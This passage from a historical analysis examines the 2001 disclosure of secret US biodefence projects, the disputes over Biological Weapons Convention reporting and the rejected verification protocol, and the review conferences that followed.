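The United States has also been accused of leaving the projects out of its annual CBM reports. Such an omission would break only a political commitment, but the facts are less open to dispute. Zanders and colleagues write that Washington had never declared the Nevada test site or the programmes that came to light in 2001. They exempt the anthrax plan because the Pentagon did not decide to go ahead with it until October 2001, so no report was due yet.

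The omissions stood out because American reports were otherwise unusually full. By one independent count of the 1998 data, the United States had declared 18 biodefence facilities and more than 1,000 full- and part-time staff. It had also declared the Battelle laboratory in Ohio that was to make the anthrax strain. Tucker observes that Washington had long presented its reports as the standard for other countries to follow, so the gaps made it harder to believe that its biodefence work was benign.

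Tucker also describes the official justification, writing that the Bush administration "seemed to imply" that CBMs, and by extension the treaty, covered only the Defense Department and not the CIA or other agencies. His note cites a conversation with Jean Pascal Zanders but no official statement, so the administration may have made the argument more carefully. As reported, the argument is poor. It would not exempt Bacchus, because DTRA is part of the Defense Department. Rosenberg describes a narrower assumption, that only the department's official biodefence programme had to be declared. That would exempt Bacchus, but it would also let any government avoid reporting a project by assigning it to a different office.

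The argument is even weaker when applied to the treaty. Article I binds states, and in 1975 the White House asked the heads of all relevant departments and agencies to certify that they complied.

Security was a better excuse. "The less information we give them about it, the better," Clarke said of hostile countries. That is a reason to withhold results and methods, but a government can report a project's existence and location without revealing them. Tucker proposed this for classified work. Leonard thought openness was itself evidence of a "clean heart", and warned that when a secret programme is exposed, other people ignore the lawyers' fine distinctions and assume the worst.

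### The trouble with judging by intent

Most of the official defence depends on intent, and Leitenberg has argued since 1970 that intent is a poor test. That year, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, he studied whether one could tell offensive from defensive research from the research alone. He concluded that it was perhaps possible, but that an observer's verdict on a single experiment depended largely on what the observer already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. Leitenberg called this the programme's "intent" and admitted that the reasoning was circular. An observer who trusts a country judges its experiments to be defensive, then counts them as further evidence that the country can be trusted.

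He then asks what evidence the United States could use against another country. Research cannot be enough, because Nixon's directive permits offensive research. Developing a single munition cannot be enough either, since the CIA did that, and American agencies have also tested devices and produced small amounts of agent for defence. That leaves only large-scale production, and a warning at that stage would come rather late. A British draft of July 1969 would have made the treaty stricter by banning research aimed at producing germ weapons, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text dropped the word "research".

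Defenders of threat assessment have mostly argued that nobody has a better test than intent, rather than that intent is a good one. In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk complained that a distinction based only on intent invited and concealed abuse. Tom Dashiell, a Pentagon biodefence official, replied that a better definition would be "extremely difficult – if not impossible – to develop". Others put the need for knowledge first. Zanders and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by K. C. Bailey as arguing that the United States should find out what was possible with germs and toxins even if others then accused it of violating the treaty.

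Two officials of the Department of Homeland Security made a more careful case in 2004, when the department was setting up a new centre for such work. Parney Albright said that to "get ahead of the emerging threat" the government had to think through how an enemy might modify germs. Colonel Gerald Parker said the centre would not make germs more dangerous merely to answer "what-if" questions. But he said it might have to reproduce a change if "validated" information, secret or published, suggested that somebody else had already made it and that American defences might fail.

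Parker's rule would probably have allowed the anthrax plan, since the Russian paper was public. The rule sets a real limit, more precise than anything Clarke offered in 2001, but the evidence may be secret, and outsiders must then trust the officials who say they have validated it. Nobody inside the government was checking all the projects together either. In 2001 each sponsor relied largely on lawyers who saw one project at a time. A former senior Clinton official conceded to Miller and colleagues that someone should have been responsible for reviewing all the projects against the country's arms-control pledges. Meselson wanted a high-level group with the authority to see every secret project and the expertise to judge whether it was legitimate, useful and worth the risk.

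## The charge of hypocrisy and the official responses

The charge of hypocrisy arose because Washington accused other governments of running secret germ-weapons programmes and had just refused inspections that might have exposed secret projects of its own. The legality of those projects was disputed, but even lawful projects could support the charge if the United States would have condemned another country for the same work.

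*Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?* (Rosenberg and Leitenberg, 2001) appeared in the *Los Angeles Times* two days after the disclosure. Rosenberg and Leitenberg wrote that the United States had labeled other countries as proliferators for similar activities, and that those countries would no doubt describe their work as threat assessment too. Some Clinton administration officials had already told Miller and colleagues that Washington would protest loudly if a country it distrusted pursued a model bomb, a germ plant and a more potent anthrax strain at the same time. Tucker later wrote that if Iran had secretly carried out the same projects, the US government would "almost certainly" have accused it of violating the BWC.

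Nobody can test that directly, but American accusations later that autumn allow a rough check. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in November that Libya and Syria had offensive programmes "in the research and development stage" and might be able to make small amounts of agent, according to Rissanen (2001), in *Acrimonious Opening for BWC Review Conference*. To an outsider, the three American projects could have looked much the same. The difference lay in Bolton's description of the Libyan and Syrian programmes as "offensive", which presumably rested on intelligence that other delegations could not check. The comparison works less well for Iraq, which had told UN inspectors that it had no biological weapons programme before they uncovered a large one.

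At the Pentagon briefing on 4 September, a reporter asked Victoria Clarke whether Russia had complied with the treaty when its scientists made the anthrax strain that the DIA wanted to copy. She did not answer, and spoke instead of American concern about weapons technology "whatever the source", according to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript. Saying yes would have meant accepting that a rival could lawfully make such a strain, while saying no would have led reporters to ask why Americans could make it.

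The protocol's inspections mainly threatened the secrecy of the anthrax plan and of later projects. Miller and colleagues reported that the Battelle laboratory in Ohio, which was to make the anthrax strain, would probably have been open to inspectors under the draft protocol. But Clear Vision and Bacchus had both ended by the end of 2000, so inspectors could not have seen either project under way. The Nevada plant might not have had to be declared, because it used only simulants and the *Times* described the declarations as covering gene-splicing and likely weapons germs. One reporter told Clarke that any member could have demanded an inspection and the United States would have had to allow it. That overstated the draft, which required a vote before any challenge investigation.

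### Secrecy and the rejection of the protocol

Officials had told the *Times* that the need to keep such projects secret was a "significant reason" for rejecting the protocol. The White House and the Pentagon denied this. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2001), Fleischer said the work was "not related at all to the protocol". When a reporter asked whether the protocol would have allowed the work, he said he had no information. He described the biodefence effort as medical countermeasures, detectors and protective systems, which do not obviously include a model bomb or a mock germ plant.

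A reporter asked Clarke whether the wish to keep these programmes secret had played any part in the rejection, and she said, "Absolutely not." In the same answer, she listed the information the protocol would reveal about American biodefence among the administration's objections. When the reporter pressed her, she said the main problem was that the protocol would make biodefence "very hard" to do.

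Clarke's denial may have been literally true but misleading. She was answering a question about *these* programmes, while the officials in the *Times* spoke of *such* projects. The people who rejected the protocol may have worried about classified biodefence in general without ever discussing Clear Vision or Bacchus. Fleischer's broader denial is harder to defend, because Mahley had publicly cited biodefence secrets in July as a main objection to the protocol.

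According to Rosenberg and Leitenberg, Mahley had also testified to Congress in July, before the disclosure, that more than one US agency carried out biological activities that could appear ambiguous, and that these agencies had objected to some monitoring measures to protect their interests. His testimony is better evidence than the anonymous remarks in the *Times* because he spoke on the record two weeks before the rejection. It shows that secrecy influenced the American position, but not that it was the deciding factor.

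At a congressional briefing on 15 November, excerpted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the former BWC negotiator James Leonard said he found it "hard to believe" that military opposition was the main reason the United States had rejected the draft protocol. He thought the drug industry had "almost certainly" played a larger part. Leonard was well informed, but he had not taken part in the decision. Mahley had agreed in July to give members of Congress the State Department evaluation that led to the rejection. Representative Henry Waxman, who organised the briefing, said they still had not received it.

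Rosenberg and Leitenberg went further, writing that by rejecting the protocol, the administration had implicitly acknowledged that the protocol could expose questionable activities and so deter violations. They had identified a tension in the official case, which presented the inspections as too weak to catch a cheat but strong enough to endanger American secrets. The administration could reply that an honest government declares its sites and exposes them to visitors, while a cheat leaves them off the list. That reply is reasonable in general, but it was awkward for Washington in September 2001 because the United States had left secret projects out of its own annual reports.

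### Who had been briefed

Clarke said that "all of the work is thoroughly briefed", and cited consultation between agencies, legal reviews and briefings to Congress. Bill Harlow, the CIA spokesman, told Miller and colleagues that his own agency had briefed the staff of the National Security Council and the appropriate congressional committees.

Harlow's statement is compatible with the rest of the *Times* account, but it omitted when the briefings took place and whether those briefed had agreed. The White House had learned of Clear Vision late, and some aides had doubts.

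Clarke's claim fits the anthrax plan, Project Jefferson, best. When a reporter asked how the public could be sure that the research was only defensive, she cited Jefferson's long record of reviews and offered to supply a chronology. Her claim does not fit the Nevada plant, which, according to the *Times*, the Pentagon had not reported to the White House. It is also hard to reconcile with the report that nobody had briefed President Clinton. Clarke did not rebut either point at the briefing.

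Accounts of what Congress knew also differ. Tucker writes that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began secret threat-assessment studies in the late 1990s without telling Congress that they had changed their policy. Both spokespeople said Congress had been briefed. These accounts could both be right, because an agency can describe one project to a committee without explaining that it now takes a broader view of what counts as defence.

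At the Pentagon briefing, a reporter asked whether the United States had developed other strains of banned agents to study them. Clarke said she would have to check. The department later added a written reply to the transcript, saying that it did not "develop biological weapons". The reply did not address whether it had developed strains for study.

### What the secrecy protected

When Clarke conceded that the published details had not harmed the programme, a reporter concluded that the government could safely discuss such projects in public. Clarke replied that the public should know about the threat and what the administration was doing about it, but she would not make "a blanket statement" about future projects.

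Her concession weakens the case for hiding the projects' existence, but not the case for hiding their results. The *Times* had published the work's sponsors, purposes and rough outline. By her account, the government could have declared about that much without damage.

An editorial published the same month, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, argued that other states would generally be reassured if a government routinely declared the location and general nature of its biodefence work. It said that if the same facts leaked, they could weaken restraint on borderline activities and help officials elsewhere who wanted to start prohibited ones.

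### A quiet response abroad

Foreign governments said little in public. European states had been the protocol's firmest supporters, but Brugger found that they had stayed silent about the disclosures. A European official told him that the European Union had not yet formally discussed them. The main exception was Gorbovsky's complaint from Moscow about the anthrax plan.

Europeans were more worried in private. A second European official told Brugger that many feared the projects would make it much easier for other countries to pass off their work as legitimate biodefence. If the Americans had seen such work elsewhere, the official said, they would have been the first to "point the finger". The official expected Western governments to raise the matter privately with Washington, and thought the disclosures could make it harder for the United States to win support for its proposals at the November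 review conference.

The public silence fits Leonard's remark that marginal violations seldom become big issues unless somebody has another reason to raise them. The Europeans wanted the United States back in the negotiations, so they had little to gain from accusing it publicly. Russia had a motive to complain but was in a weak position to do so, because its own scientists had made the strain and its military sites remained closed.

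The attacks of 11 September gave governments another reason to keep quiet. Brugger's second official said they might soften criticism of the American proposals.

### The anthrax letters and the fate of the plan

The anthrax letters of that autumn infected more than 20 people and killed five, by Tucker's count. They made defensive research much easier to justify. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million at the time of the attacks to about $7.6 billion in the administration's request for 2005. In April 2004 President Bush signed a directive that required an assessment of new biological threats every two years. Threat assessment, which a few agencies had carried out in secret in the 1990s, became a permanent and acknowledged part of American policy.

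After the disclosure, the Pentagon decided in October to go ahead with the plan to recreate the Russian strain. It is less clear whether Battelle ever made it. Meselson called the project "an attempt" that December, and Tucker still described it as a plan in October 2004. The alternative was to obtain a sample from Russia, but Moscow refused to share the strain. Three years after the disclosure, Tucker wrote that this refusal was undermining cooperation between the two countries on biodefence.

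Some supporters of the protocol hoped that the letters would change the administration's mind about inspections. At the November briefing, Elisa Harris said that by all indications they had not.

### Accusations in Geneva

The review conference opened on 19 November 2001, 11 weeks after the *Times* article. Bolton broke with custom by naming countries. He accused Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria of having biological weapons programmes and said Sudan was increasingly interested in one. He said the United States would contact other countries privately. "Before we consider new ways to strengthen the BWC", he said, members had to confront the many states that were breaking it, according to AFP's *Germ Warfare Treaty Talks Dominated By Attacks Against US* (2001).

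Iran, Iraq and Libya used their right of reply but, in Rissanen's account, did not bring up the American projects. Iraq said that UN inspectors had overseen the destruction of its programme and that it feared an American attack. Iran suspected the United States of seeking confrontation because it now opposed multilateral agreements. Libya called the accusations "nothing new".

According to Rissanen's *Calm After the Storm* (2001), the failed protocol dominated the general debate that followed. China called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable". Cuba complained that the United States had demanded weaker clauses for years and then rejected the text partly because it was weak. New Zealand made a point of calling biodefence programmes "essential" and consistent with the treaty. China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan were now among the keenest to resume negotiations, but six months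 earlier they had themselves resisted moving to the chairman's compromise text.

The United States proposed mostly national measures. Governments would pass criminal laws against germ weapons, restrict access to dangerous germs and adopt a code of conduct for scientists. The UN secretary-general would be able to send inspectors after a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack, and members could use a voluntary procedure to settle doubts about one another. None of these measures would have required a government to declare a project such as Bacchus. Bolton also suggested that countries explore national oversight of high-risk experiments, though the *Times* had just shown that Washington had no central system for reviewing its own.

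On 7 December, less than two hours before the conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed annual meetings of the members on condition that they end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. It had not warned its closest allies. According to Rissanen's *Anger After The Ambush*, European Union delegates were reportedly so upset that they boycotted a meeting of the Western group. To avoid complete failure, the members suspended the conference for a year.

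By the following autumn, American envoys were telling allies that the two sides were too far apart and that further talks should be postponed until 2006, as Slevin (2002) reported in *U.S. Drops Bid to Strengthen Germ Warfare Accord*. They threatened to publish a list of suspected violators if the conference did more than set the date of the next one, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Attempts to Sink BWC Review Conference*. The threat suggests that the secret projects had not made the United States reluctant to accuse others.

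In November 2002, 94 members agreed on a modest programme. The Fifth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (2002) provides for one-week meetings each year from 2003 to 2005 on national laws, the security of dangerous germs, responses to alleged attacks, disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists. These subjects closely followed the American proposals of the year before and did not include verification or the reporting of biodefence work.

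### Calls for openness, and the treaty since

Meselson thought that Congress and the public should be able to learn the location, nature and rationale of legitimate biodefence work, and that a high-level group should be able to examine every secret project. Such an internal group might have stopped an ill-judged project or caught one that the White House had missed, but foreign governments would have had no reason to trust it. Public information could reassure them, though they could not tell from it whether the government had left something out.

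Tucker wanted biodefence projects to be open by default, and any agency that sought to classify one would have to justify the secrecy. He also proposed a formal system of joint research with Canada and the European Union, so that other governments would learn about American threat assessment by taking part in it. His reason was what he called a biological security dilemma. Governments cannot reliably judge a rival's intentions, so they react to what it can do, and one country's defensive studies can prompt another to begin its own.

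The Soviet programme offers some support for this. Kanatjan Alibekov, the first director of the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, later wrote that he had believed the American renunciation of germ weapons was a hoax. But the renunciation was real and had been made in public, which suggests that openness alone may not persuade a government that expects deceit. Enemark goes further than Tucker and concludes that threat-assessment projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against such attacks.

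It is harder to show that the three projects themselves had this effect. Gorbovsky's remark, made within a day of the disclosure, is the clearest case of a foreign official using one of the projects against the United States. The European official and Meselson were warning about what other governments might do. Three years later, Tucker still wrote that rivals "may decide" to pursue similar work, and he did not name a country that had cited the American projects to excuse its own.

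The members have not replaced the protocol, although in 2025 one of their working groups still treated the 1994 mandate as in force. The annual reports are still not legally binding, so a government that leaves out a secret project today breaks the same kind of promise the United States broke before 2001.
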